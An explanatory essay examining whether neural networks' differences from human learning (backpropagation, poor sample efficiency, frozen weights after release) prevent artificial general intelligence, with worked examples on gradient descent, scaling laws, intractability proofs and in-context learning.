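# Does machine learning lack a human way of learning, and does that keep it from artificial general intelligence?

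## What the claim says and what it means for a machine to learn

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which engineers build programs that improve with data, instead of writing every rule by hand. Its dominant tool is the artificial neural network, a large web of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, an adjustable number that sets its strength, and the weights together store what the network has learned. Such networks now hold conversations, write software and beat people at chess.

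Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more ambitious goal, a system that matches a capable adult across the whole range of cognitive work, including learning new work. Researchers disagree about the exact definition and how close anyone is to achieving AGI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said when it released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that the model likely marked the onset of AGI, as Franzen reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026). Many researchers doubt that today's networks can reach AGI without large changes, because the networks do not learn as people do.

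In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) illustrate the complaint with a toddler who finds a new toy. The toddler may handle it at random, copy another child, follow a parent's instructions, or stop and imagine what the toy could do, and she switches between these on her own. AI developers mostly use separate training procedures for the corresponding kinds of learning, and human experts choose the data and the order. The three researchers write that a model learns "essentially nothing" once it is deployed.

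### Three versions of the claim

That complaint combines three claims that researchers can test separately. The first is that networks use a different and worse learning rule than the brain does, where a learning rule is the procedure that determines how each weight changes. The second is that current systems have poor sample efficiency, meaning that they need far more text, images or practice than a person does to reach the same level. The third is that a network stops learning when its developer releases it, while an employee keeps learning for as long as she holds the job.

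A network can have one of these features without another. It could use the standard rule and still learn from few examples, if it started with the right structure. It could also keep learning every day but learn very slowly.

Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, grants much of this at the outset. AI systems train on vastly more data than any person meets, he writes, and their learning algorithms have no known biological implementation. He still treats them as a provisional model of human learning, reasoning that nobody has a well-developed theory of the mechanisms of human learning. That is awkward for the learning-rule version, because showing that the network's rule is worse than the brain's requires knowing the brain's rule.

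All this bears on AGI only if the missing ability is necessary for it. The essay *Continual Learning* argues that if continual learning (gaining new knowledge and skill throughout use while keeping the old) is a prerequisite for general intelligence, and nobody understands how to build it, then confident dates for AGI are an illusion. It is hard to establish that continual learning is a prerequisite. People are the only known case of general intelligence. *ARC-AGI Series*, ARC Prize's guide to a family of reasoning tests, gives this as the reason for measuring machines against them. But we can't tell from a single case which of its features are essential.

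The premise is also stronger for some versions of the claim than for others. It looks weakest for the version about the learning rule, since two different procedures can produce the same ability. It is more convincing for the version about data when examples are scarce, as with a rare disease or one company's private software. It is nearly true by definition for the version about learning during deployment if AGI includes learning new work, though the definition doesn't settle whether that learning has to happen in the weights.

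### The parts of a learning function

Rothschild defines learning very generally, as any computational process that uses input data to improve performance. He notes that by this definition a word processor learns when it changes the font on request. The narrower concept of a learning function is more useful here. It is the combination of architecture, objective and learning rule that turns experience into changed behaviour.

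The architecture is the arrangement of units and connections. It determines what the network could compute under some setting of its weights, and it makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Nearly all large language models use an architecture called the transformer, which can use earlier words directly when it processes each word.

The objective is the quantity that training pushes down (a loss) or up (a reward). Dupoux and colleagues write the loss version as

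$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(x_{\text{in}}),\, x_{\text{tar}}\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $f_\theta$ for the network that has those weights. From each piece of data $x$ in a collection $\mathcal{D}$, the developer's procedure makes an input and a target. Training looks for the weights that make the average mismatch $\mathcal{L}$ between the network's output and the target as small as possible. A system that learns by acting has a different objective, the expected sum of its rewards over time:

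$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The policy $\pi$ chooses an action $a_t$ in each situation $s_t$, the reward function $r$ scores it, and the factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Dupoux and colleagues find that a learner that only observes has no built-in way to decide which data to get next and struggles to tell causes from correlations. They find that a learner that acts can discover what its actions cause, but often needs enormous numbers of attempts to master even simple tasks.

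The last part is the learning rule, which in current networks is gradient descent with backpropagation. For each weight, the computer calculates how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then adjusts it slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

A complaint that machines don't learn like humans may concern any of these parts. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from reward, has said that supervised learning (training on inputs paired with correct answers) is "not something that happens in nature". This is a criticism of the objective, and a brain-like learning rule would not answer it. Rothschild replies that natural learners may turn their problems into supervised ones by generating the feedback internally. Similarly, if a network needs a thousand times more examples than a child, the cause may be the learning rule, but it may equally be the architecture, the objective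 or what the child started with.

### One step of backpropagation

A network with two weights is enough to show the calculation. The network multiplies its input, 1, by the weight $w_1 = 0.5$ and then by the weight $w_2 = 2$, so the output is 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1. The target is 2, and the loss is half the squared error, ½ × (1 − 2)² = 0.5.

Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards. The output minus the target is −1. The weight $w_2$ multiplies a signal of 0.5, so a small rise in $w_2$ raises the output by half as much. The gradient of $w_2$, which is the rate at which the loss changes as $w_2$ changes, is therefore −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. A change in $w_1$ passes through $w_2$, which doubles it, so the gradient of $w_1$ is −1 × 2 × 1 = −2.

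Gradient descent then multiplies each weight's gradient by a step size, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, $w_1$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and $w_2$ from 2 to 2.05. The new output is 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435, and the loss falls to about 0.16. A second step raises the output to about 1.70. Training a large model takes very many such steps over billions of weights or more.

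The update of $w_1$ contains the factor 2, the value of $w_2$. In a deep network, the correction to an early connection likewise depends on the strengths of the connections after it. A computer has all of those numbers in memory, but a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, has no obvious access to the strength of another synapse further along. The best-known biological objection to backpropagation starts from this problem. The update also contains no term that protects what the network has already learned, which helps explain why training on something new can erase old abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

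### How developers make a language model

A language model begins with random weights. In pretraining, the longest stage, the developer trains it to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the next token. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it is about 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and about 0.69 for 0.5. Backpropagation carries that error back through the whole network.

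Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller and more carefully chosen data, such as questions with good answers. They also ask people which of several replies is better and train the model towards the preferred ones. Next, they use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. The model produces many attempts, the program rewards the ones that succeed, and training makes the steps in those attempts more likely.

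After that, the developer stops changing the weights and releases the model. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, notes that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its weights. A developer may later train a new version on records of conversations, but people make that decision, and the training happens outside the conversation. Dupoux and colleagues describe learning in such systems as "outsourced" to human experts.

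A released model can still adapt to its input. If a user types in the rules and a short word list of an invented language and asks for a translation, the model may translate well, even though no training text contained that language. Researchers call this in-context learning, and OpenAI first demonstrated it with GPT-3 in 2020. The rules and word list change the activity inside the network, and therefore its answers, but they don't change its weights. In a new conversation without them, the model can no longer translate the language. Many products partly make up for this by saving notes in a separate database and adding them to the input when they seem relevant.

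Much of the dispute about deployment depends on whether in-context learning counts as learning. It clearly counts under Rothschild's broad definition, since the model uses input data to perform better. It does not count under the definition in Transformer's article, which equates learning with updating weights. On that narrower reading, the deployment version of the claim only describes how companies ship ordinary language models, and it needs no experiment. The more interesting reading is that such a system cannot build up skill over months of use by any means, including keeping notes, and whether that is true is an empirical question. *Continual Learning* distinguishes storing an experience from learning from it. A household robot with a log of the plants it watered last week has stored its experience. It would have learned from that experience if a season of watering had made it better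 at judging which plants need water, including kinds it had not seen before.

### How people learn

Evolution gives a newborn a structured nervous system and a body that narrows the learning problem, so neither its brain nor its behaviour starts from the equivalent of random weights. ARC Prize, following the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, uses the term "core knowledge" for the cognitive building blocks that are present at birth or appear very early with little instruction. Dupoux and colleagues point out that inherited limits may also act as a curriculum. Infants see poorly and move their muscles in linked groups, so they have fewer details and movements to sort out at first.

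Years of development follow. At six months, infants can tell apart both individual human faces and individual monkey faces. By nine months, they have specialised in human faces and lost this ability for monkey faces. Between six and twelve months, they get better at distinguishing the sounds of their native language and worse at distinguishing foreign ones. A child learning to walk rolls, crawls, wobbles and falls for months, rather than starting by imitating how adults move.

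Adults can also remember an event after experiencing it only once. In the standard account, which Transformer summarises, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores new events in groups of neurons that overlap little, so that a new memory does not overwrite the others. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, changes gradually and most resembles an artificial network. Over time, some of what the hippocampus stored becomes lasting knowledge that depends less on it, a process called consolidation. A standard language model learns slowly during training and holds temporary information in its input, but it has no built-in way to transfer that information into its weights.

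This makes it harder to compare how much data humans and machines need, because the comparison depends on what pretraining corresponds to in a human. If it corresponds to childhood, a model that reads a large part of the internet looks far less efficient than a child. If it corresponds to evolution and childhood together, it is fairer to compare an adult learning an unfamiliar task with a pretrained model learning the same task. These are different experiments, and a machine could do badly on one and well on the other.

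### Definitions of AGI with and without learning

How much human-like learning matters depends on how AGI is defined. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks that AGI arrived with the first large language models because users could ask them an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn much better.

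Bach's standard is close to the one the computer scientist François Chollet proposed in 2019. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking account of the learner's priors (what it knows or assumes beforehand), its experience, and how much the tasks differ from that experience. He considers skill alone a poor guide to intelligence, since a developer can give a system any level of skill with enough data or built-in knowledge. If two players start with the same knowledge and reach equal strength at a new game, one after a hundred rounds and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense. ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. Under that definition, the data version of the claim needs no extra premise that such efficiency is necessary for AGI.

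*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) credits definitions of this kind with providing a measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks. Measuring learning is difficult, however. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that "learning" covers different activities in people and machines, so a tester must choose between supplying correct answers and letting the subject explore. It also objects that nobody learns at a constant rate, so a single efficiency figure hides the shape of the learning curve. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) warns that if AGI means the ability to learn any task a human can, sufficiently broad pretraining may merely simulate the learning.

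That worry is now practical. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, tests how efficiently a system picks up new skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 62.7% with a neutral one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The test compares a system's efficiency with people's by counting actions inside the environments, so it leaves out pretraining. ARC Prize itself said that such a score does not prove AGI, because closed, deterministic puzzles lack the open-endedness of the real world.

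*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases its classification of human abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of test results, and makes each of ten broad abilities worth ten points. Two OpenAI models scored as follows.

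| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to take in, consolidate and keep new information from recent experience. The sample tests are everyday tasks, such as recalling the name of someone met yesterday or formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Both models scored zero on every part. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long inputs and database searches as workarounds that hide the gap and are too expensive and unwieldy for work that builds on weeks of context. A sceptic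 could answer that a model with a good file of notes would pass several of those tests, and that the scorer must decide whether to give credit for using notes.

The way scores are combined also matters. With equal weights, a system with no long-term memory storage could still reach 90%, though Hendrycks and colleagues say it would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses totals in which strength in one ability cannot make up for the absence of another. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and then takes a root, so a true zero in any ability makes the total zero. Using the geometric mean therefore assumes that memory storage is necessary for general intelligence, whereas an ordinary average counts it as one tenth.

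OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", with no mention of cognitive abilities. The best defence of such definitions, given in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), is that they tie an abstract debate to a measurable effect on work, which is what society cares about. The paper also reports the standard criticism that economic value is not a cognitive property. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point with the iPhone, which earns billions but is not generally intelligent.

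If artificial general intelligence is defined economically, learning matters only as a means to doing valuable work. A system that had gained every skill a job requires in pretraining could do that job for years without learning anything new. Much paid work does not allow this, because employers, tools and customers change and a good deal of what a worker needs to know is not written down. How much the lack of human-like learning holds a system back therefore depends on how much valuable work it can do with fixed weights, a long input and a file of notes.

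## What mathematical results say about the limits of current training

No accepted theorem rules out a neural network that matches a capable adult, and the best-known theorem about networks is encouraging. In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a network with a single layer of units between its input and its output can come as close as anyone likes to any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, provided it has enough units. Mathematicians call results of this kind universal approximation theorems. In Cybenko's version, for every continuous function $f$ of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, and every margin of error above zero, there is a network

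$$G(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

that stays within that margin of $f$ everywhere. Here $m$ is the number of units, $v_j$, $w_j$ and $b_j$ are adjustable numbers, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1.

A network with one input can approximate any continuous curve by adding up enough narrow blocks of the right heights, like the bars of a chart. A unit with a very large weight behaves like a switch whose output jumps from 0 to 1 at a chosen point, and subtracting a second switch that jumps slightly later leaves one block. This method is impractical with many inputs, because dividing each input's range into ten parts takes 10 blocks for one input and $10^{20}$ for twenty.

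Cybenko's proof guarantees that good weights exist, but it does not involve data or training and gives no method for finding those weights. A network might reproduce all of its training examples and still give absurd answers between them. Universal approximation therefore answers the objection that networks cannot represent whatever function a mind computes, but it leaves open whether training can find the right weights.

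Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject these theorems as an argument for AGI and claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and that intelligent behaviour takes place in open-ended, non-ergodic environments, which roughly means that even a long record of the past may not represent what comes next. They are right that a network's power to represent functions does not make AGI achievable. But their impossibility claim also assumes that general intelligence requires an accurate model of such environments. People manage in them with rough models, so a machine presumably could too.

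### Why every efficient learner needs a prior

Suppose a learner has to work out a rule that turns the answers to three yes-or-no questions into a single yes or no. There are eight possible sets of answers, and so $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. The learner sees the correct output for six of the eight sets. Four rules still fit what it has seen, one for each possible combination of outputs for the remaining two sets. Whatever the learner guesses for either of those sets, the guess is right under two of the four rules and wrong under the other two. If all the rules are equally likely, no method does better than a coin flip on the unseen cases.

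David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems from the 1990s generalise this example. Every learning method performs equally well on unseen cases when performance is averaged over all possible rules.

Now suppose the learner assumes that only the first answer matters. Four rules fit that assumption. Two examples are enough to pick out the right one, as long as the first answer is yes in one and no in the other, whereas a learner without any prior needs all eight. If the second answer also matters, this prior will mislead the learner.

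Sample efficiency therefore always depends on a learner's prior. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, makes the same point about inductive biases, the usual term for the priors built into a learning system. He writes that no model is guaranteed to beat another on an arbitrary problem, but that a good model exists for any particular computable function. His example is the convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image. Researchers believe it learns easily from photographs because this design suits the structure of natural images.

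A person who learns something faster than a network may therefore have a better learning method or a more suitable prior, and the theorems don't establish which. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) doubts that an inherited prior explains much of the difference. He notes that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, only 1–2% of which codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. He concludes that evolution can't have stored the equivalent of a pretrained network and more probably found good settings and loss functions for learning within a lifetime.

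This is a strong argument against inherited weights, because the size of the genome limits how much detailed knowledge a newborn can have. It is a weaker argument against inherited priors in general, because even a very short prior can greatly reduce the data needed for learning. For example, "Only the first answer matters" is five words long, but it cuts the number of examples needed from eight to two. Similarly, a programmer can specify a convolutional network in a few lines of code.

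### How much data a larger model could save

Some researchers expect the gap in sample efficiency to shrink as models grow, since larger models need less data to reach a given loss. A scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data, makes it possible to calculate how far this could go. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the most influential one in 2022, and researchers often call it the Chinchilla law after the model in the same paper:

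$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponents $a$ and $b$ at 0.34 and 0.28.

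The calculation starts from a model that spends its computing budget in the best way. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so at a fixed budget a developer who adds 1% to the weights must give up about 1% of the data. The weight term then falls by about $a$ per cent of itself, and the data term rises by about $b$ per cent of itself. At the best split these two changes cancel:

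$$a\,\frac{A}{N^{a}} = b\,\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

The weight term is therefore $b/a$ times the data term, or 0.82 times with these exponents. If the data term is 0.100, the weight term is 0.082. Making the number of weights infinite removes the 0.082, so the data term can rise from 0.100 to 0.182 before the loss is back where it started. That is an increase of 1.82 times. Because the term changes only with the 0.28th power of the data, the model can reach the old loss with $1.82^{1/0.28}$, or about 8.5, times less data. In general,

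$$\frac{D}{D_\infty} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

where $D_\infty$ is the data that the infinitely large model needs. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues tried to reproduce the fit, found problems with it, and arrived at exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. With those numbers the saving is a factor of about 7.

Patel uses this result, rounding the factor to ten, to argue that growth alone can't make models learn as efficiently as people. He estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He puts the human advantage between a thousandfold and a millionfold, and concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

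Some people hope that a model as large as the brain would need far less data. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts the largest models at roughly 5 trillion weights, so a model with one weight per synapse would be 20 times as large. Under Hoffmann's formula, that increase reduces the data needed by a factor of about 4.5. Even an infinitely large model would reduce it by a factor of less than 9.

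The result depends on the size of the starting model. Developers often train models that are small for their data, because small models are cheaper to run. If the starting model is ten times smaller than the best size for its data, replacing it with an infinitely large one reduces the data needed by a factor of about 40. Moving to a balanced model gives a factor of 4.6, and going from there to infinite size multiplies that by the usual 8.5. For a thousandfold reduction, the starting model would have to be more than 300 times too small.

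A more serious difficulty is that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla law to one way of training, a single pass over abundant text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models of different sizes on scarce data. With 100 million tokens and a single pass, the loss rose from 4.87 for a model of 72 million weights to 5.30 for one of 1.4 billion. The Chinchilla law can't produce that pattern, since its weight term only shrinks as a model grows. Larger models again outperformed smaller ones once the researchers allowed repeated passes and strengthened weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero and discourages memorising. Even then, extra data helped large models more than small ones, whereas the Chinchilla law predicts the same benefit for every size.

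Xu and colleagues proposed a law in which the two shortages interact:

$$L = 0.306 + \left(\frac{39.3}{N^{0.796}} + \frac{92.4}{U^{0.697}}\right)^{0.179}$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $U$ is the number of distinct tokens, both in billions. The researchers fitted both kinds of law to runs with up to 300 million tokens, then predicted the runs with 400 million. The typical error was 0.006 for the new law and 0.031 for the Chinchilla form. Repeating the derivation with the new law gives a smaller saving.

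| Fitted law | Exponent for weights | Exponent for data | Data saved by infinite weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 7 times |
| Xu and colleagues, Chinchilla form | 0.52 | 0.29 | 4.6 times |
| Xu and colleagues, interacting form | 0.80 | 0.70 | 2.5 times |

The lower two rows come from models that are very small by current standards. The calculation also assumes the same balance of weights and data at the start, which only roughly fits training with repeated data. Still, the two rows support Patel's remark that other constants would not change the nature of the result.

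These results don't limit how much data a different training method could save. In Hoffmann's formula, a method that made the constant $B$ seven times smaller would need about a thousand times less data with the same model size. The formula doesn't show whether such a method exists.

Patel's comparison also has a problem, because the factor of 8.5 applies to two models at the same loss and nobody has matched people and models in this way. A training set of 100 trillion tokens contains far more languages, facts and computer code than any person encounters, and the model's low loss partly reflects that. If a fair comparison with a person would use a higher loss, the model needs much less data to reach it. For example, letting the data term double cuts the data about twelvefold, a larger reduction than making the model infinitely large would give. Patel partly answers this by observing that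 even pretrained models need examples from hundreds of experts for each new professional skill, but the scaling law doesn't cover that stage of training. The law does make it implausible that larger models of the same kind, trained in the same way, will close a gap of a thousandfold or more, but it can't be used to determine how large the gap is or what causes it.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

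Scaling laws summarise measurements of existing methods, so a new method may not follow them. A proof about every possible method would be much stronger, and van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They argue that creating human-like cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the computation needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could do it.

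They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations paired with the ways people behave in them. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thought is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves like a person certainly exists. Her task is to find one of limited length, and they set her a low bar. With some reasonable probability, her program $A$ must satisfy

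$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\geq\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

$B$ is the set of all behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that a person might show in situation $s$. The fraction on the right is the chance that a random behaviour would pass as human. The program only has to beat that chance by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, which may shrink as situations become more complex, though not too quickly. The researchers call this problem AI-by-Learning.

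The proof connects it to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that computer scientists already know to be intractable. Its samples are strings of zeros and ones, each labeled 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip, and the task is to find out which.

1. Suppose that some method solves AI-by-Learning quickly.
2. Give it samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
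3. If a perfect short program exists, the method will find a program that beats chance. If none exists, it has nothing of the kind to find.
4. Test the program it returns on fresh samples. The score reveals which case is true, so the method has quickly solved an intractable problem. No such method can exist, on the standard assumption that these problems have no fast solution.

Van Rooij and colleagues treat the result as a minimum estimate of the difficulty, because real engineers have worse data than Dr. Ingenia. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

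Guerzhoy's reply concerns the second step. The problem is described with $\mathcal{D}$ as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof lets $\mathcal{D}$ be any distribution that a fast program could generate. A method that works well on human behaviour might fail on the strings of zeros and ones, in which case the argument doesn't apply. If the method has to work on every such distribution, the proof can succeed, but it shows only that some distributions are too hard to learn, which Leslie Valiant had already pointed out in 1984.

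To show that something in the proof must be wrong, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every step of the proof still applies, so learning to label these photographs should also be intractable, yet networks have done it since 2012. The proof would also make it intractable to learn to tell bright images from dark ones, which is trivial. He compares the error to calling a particular logic puzzle unsolvable because puzzles of that type are hard in the worst case, when many of them have a structure that makes them easy.

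Human behaviour has plenty of structure. For example, anyone predicting a chess player's next move can rule out every illegal one. One known example of an unlearnable pattern is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can recover it. Nobody has shown that everyday human behaviour resembles this. A defender of the proof might answer that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including one that encrypts a message with a secret key. Guerzhoy agrees that no learner could predict the encrypted message without the key, but he doubts that this failure is interesting. He adds that the task may become much easier if the data include the person's intermediate steps.

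Guerzhoy's reply defeats the proof as a proof about human behaviour, but it does not show that the learning problem is tractable. He acknowledges this and allows that people may never find suitable inductive biases for AGI. The proof ends up close to the no-free-lunch theorems, because a learner that must cope with every distribution will fail on some. Children learn to behave like the adults around them from a limited sample of adult behaviour, so the task is clearly feasible for a learner with the right prior. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly answer that a child starts with a human brain and never has to search for one. Whether engineers can find an equally suitable prior is an open question that the theorem does not settle.

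### Two arguments against fixed weights

The results so far concern training. Two further arguments concern what happens when training ends and the weights stop changing.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that imitation can't teach a model to keep learning. He imagines a transformer trained to predict another program's moves as that program learns an Atari game. The program, a deep Q-network, starts with random weights and improves over a million rounds by updating them in response to the score. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights. Byrnes grants that the frozen transformer may copy the program's play at a given level of skill. But to copy how the program improves, it would have to reproduce the effect of a million weight updates using only the temporary activity inside its own network.

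An ideal imitator could consider every possible algorithm and would eventually find the deep Q-network's learning algorithm among them. A transformer can only find the closest match that its fixed computation allows, and Byrnes sees no reason to expect that match to be a complete learning algorithm of a different design. Similarly, a language model might imitate a person before or after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the learning in between in a way that would extend to someone spending years on a field absent from the training data. He does not conclude that language models can't reach superintelligence, and he accepts that a system could continue to learn if ordinary code kept updating its weights.

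Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed describe their "big world hypothesis" in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview. The hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents, so an agent's knowledge is always a severe approximation. Sutton argues that an agent must keep learning so it can fit its approximation to the part of the world it is in now. The two have a stake in the argument because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents of this kind.

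Suppose the temperature alternates between 10 and 20 degrees, changing every hundred days, and an agent can store only one number as its forecast. The best permanent forecast is 15 degrees, which gives a squared error of 25 every day. An agent that replaces its forecast each evening with that day's temperature is wrong only on the day of a change, when its squared error is 100, so its average is 1 per day.

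The interviewer, Sonya Huang of Sequoia, objected that self-driving car companies train largely in simulation and do well. Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting the simulation whenever it failed to match real roads, so people were doing the continual learning for the machine. He thinks an agent should build its own simulator from experience and correct it as it goes. Sutton called synthetic data (examples that a program generates) "a big mistake", because any such program simulates a world far smaller than the real one.

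Like Landgrebe and Smith, they hold that the world exceeds any model of it, but they conclude that machines must keep learning, whereas Landgrebe and Smith conclude that AGI is impossible. The temperature example also shows a gap in the argument against fixed weights. A frozen program that always predicts tomorrow's temperature will be the same as today's does exactly as well as the agent that updates its forecast, as long as it receives each day's temperature as input. A big world requires an agent to adapt, but the adaptation could happen in the input and the network's activity rather than in the weights.

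### Learning inside a forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output with its weights unchanged. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that such a pass can carry out a step of gradient descent. Suppose the input contains $n$ examples, each a list of numbers $x_i$ with an answer $y_i$, followed by a new case $x$. A simple learner would predict answers by multiplying each list by weights $W$. If it starts with $W = 0$ and takes one step of gradient descent on its squared error, with learning rate $\eta$, its prediction for the new case is

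$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

The prediction is a sum of the known answers, each weighted by how well its example matches the new case. Attention, the part of a transformer that draws on earlier words, computes nearly the same thing. It compares the current position with each earlier one and adds up information from them in proportion to the match. In a simplified form called linear attention, the two calculations can be identical. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the new case 3 and $\eta = 0.4$, the formula gives 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. The layer has picked up the rule "double it" from two examples without any change to its own weights.

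Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small transformers with linear attention on many problems of this type, and the trained models closely matched gradient descent. Models with more layers could carry out more steps of gradient descent. A model with fixed weights can therefore run a simple but real learning algorithm on its input.

Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi dispute how much this explains about ordinary language models. They object that the experiments trained networks specifically to learn from examples in the input, whereas a language model acquires that ability as a by-product of predicting text. When they compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, the two behaved differently. One difference was that reordering the examples can change a language model's answer, but it does not change the sum in the formula.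 Their evidence counts against the idea that language models run gradient descent internally, but the models could still be running some other learning algorithm.

In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind ran a more direct test of Byrnes's argument. They recorded the learning histories of reinforcement-learning programs on many small tasks, from first attempts to skilled play, and trained a transformer to predict each next action from the history before it. On new tasks of the same kind, the transformer improved with practice even though its weights were frozen. So imitation produced a model that kept learning, at least for a while. Byrnes hesitates to take the result at face value. The tasks were also simple and closely related, so they don't test the case he cares about most, which is years of work that create a new field of knowledge.

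The dispute is therefore about how much a frozen model can learn. A single forward pass can take only as many steps as the network has layers, far fewer than a million updates, and a model's input has a maximum length. External memory can overcome both limits in principle. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans showed that Flan-U-PaLM, a Google language model, could simulate a universal computer with its weights unchanged when given an external memory it could read and write. A universal computer can run any program, including one that trains another network. Doing this through a language model would be extremely slow, and someone would still have to supply the program. If the model instead ran code on an ordinary computer, it would avoid the slowness, but the learning would then come from the code that updates the weights, which Byrnes already accepts as a way to keep learning.

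## How the brain changes its connections, compared with backpropagation

Neuroscientists have found only parts of the brain's learning rule so far. If they knew the whole rule, engineers could put it into a network and see whether the network learned better. Researchers already have good reasons to doubt that the brain runs backpropagation in the form that computers do.

A synapse can respond to little more than the activity of the two cells it joins and chemicals in the fluid around it. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a rule that uses only this local information: a connection grows stronger when the first cell repeatedly helps to make the second one fire. But Hebb's rule doesn't include a measure of error, so by itself it can't correct a cell whose activity led to a bad result several steps later. The task of working out which connections caused an error is called the credit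 assignment problem. Backpropagation solves it exactly, but uses information that a synapse doesn't seem to have.

### Why backpropagation looks implausible in a brain

Backpropagation sends the error back through the same weights that carried the signal forward. Synapses carry signals in one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections running backwards. Each backward connection would have to match the strength of its forward counterpart, even as that strength changed. This is called the weight transport problem. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists the need for symmetric weights, global coordination and long-range communication as the reasons researchers have long considered backpropagation implausible in the cortex.

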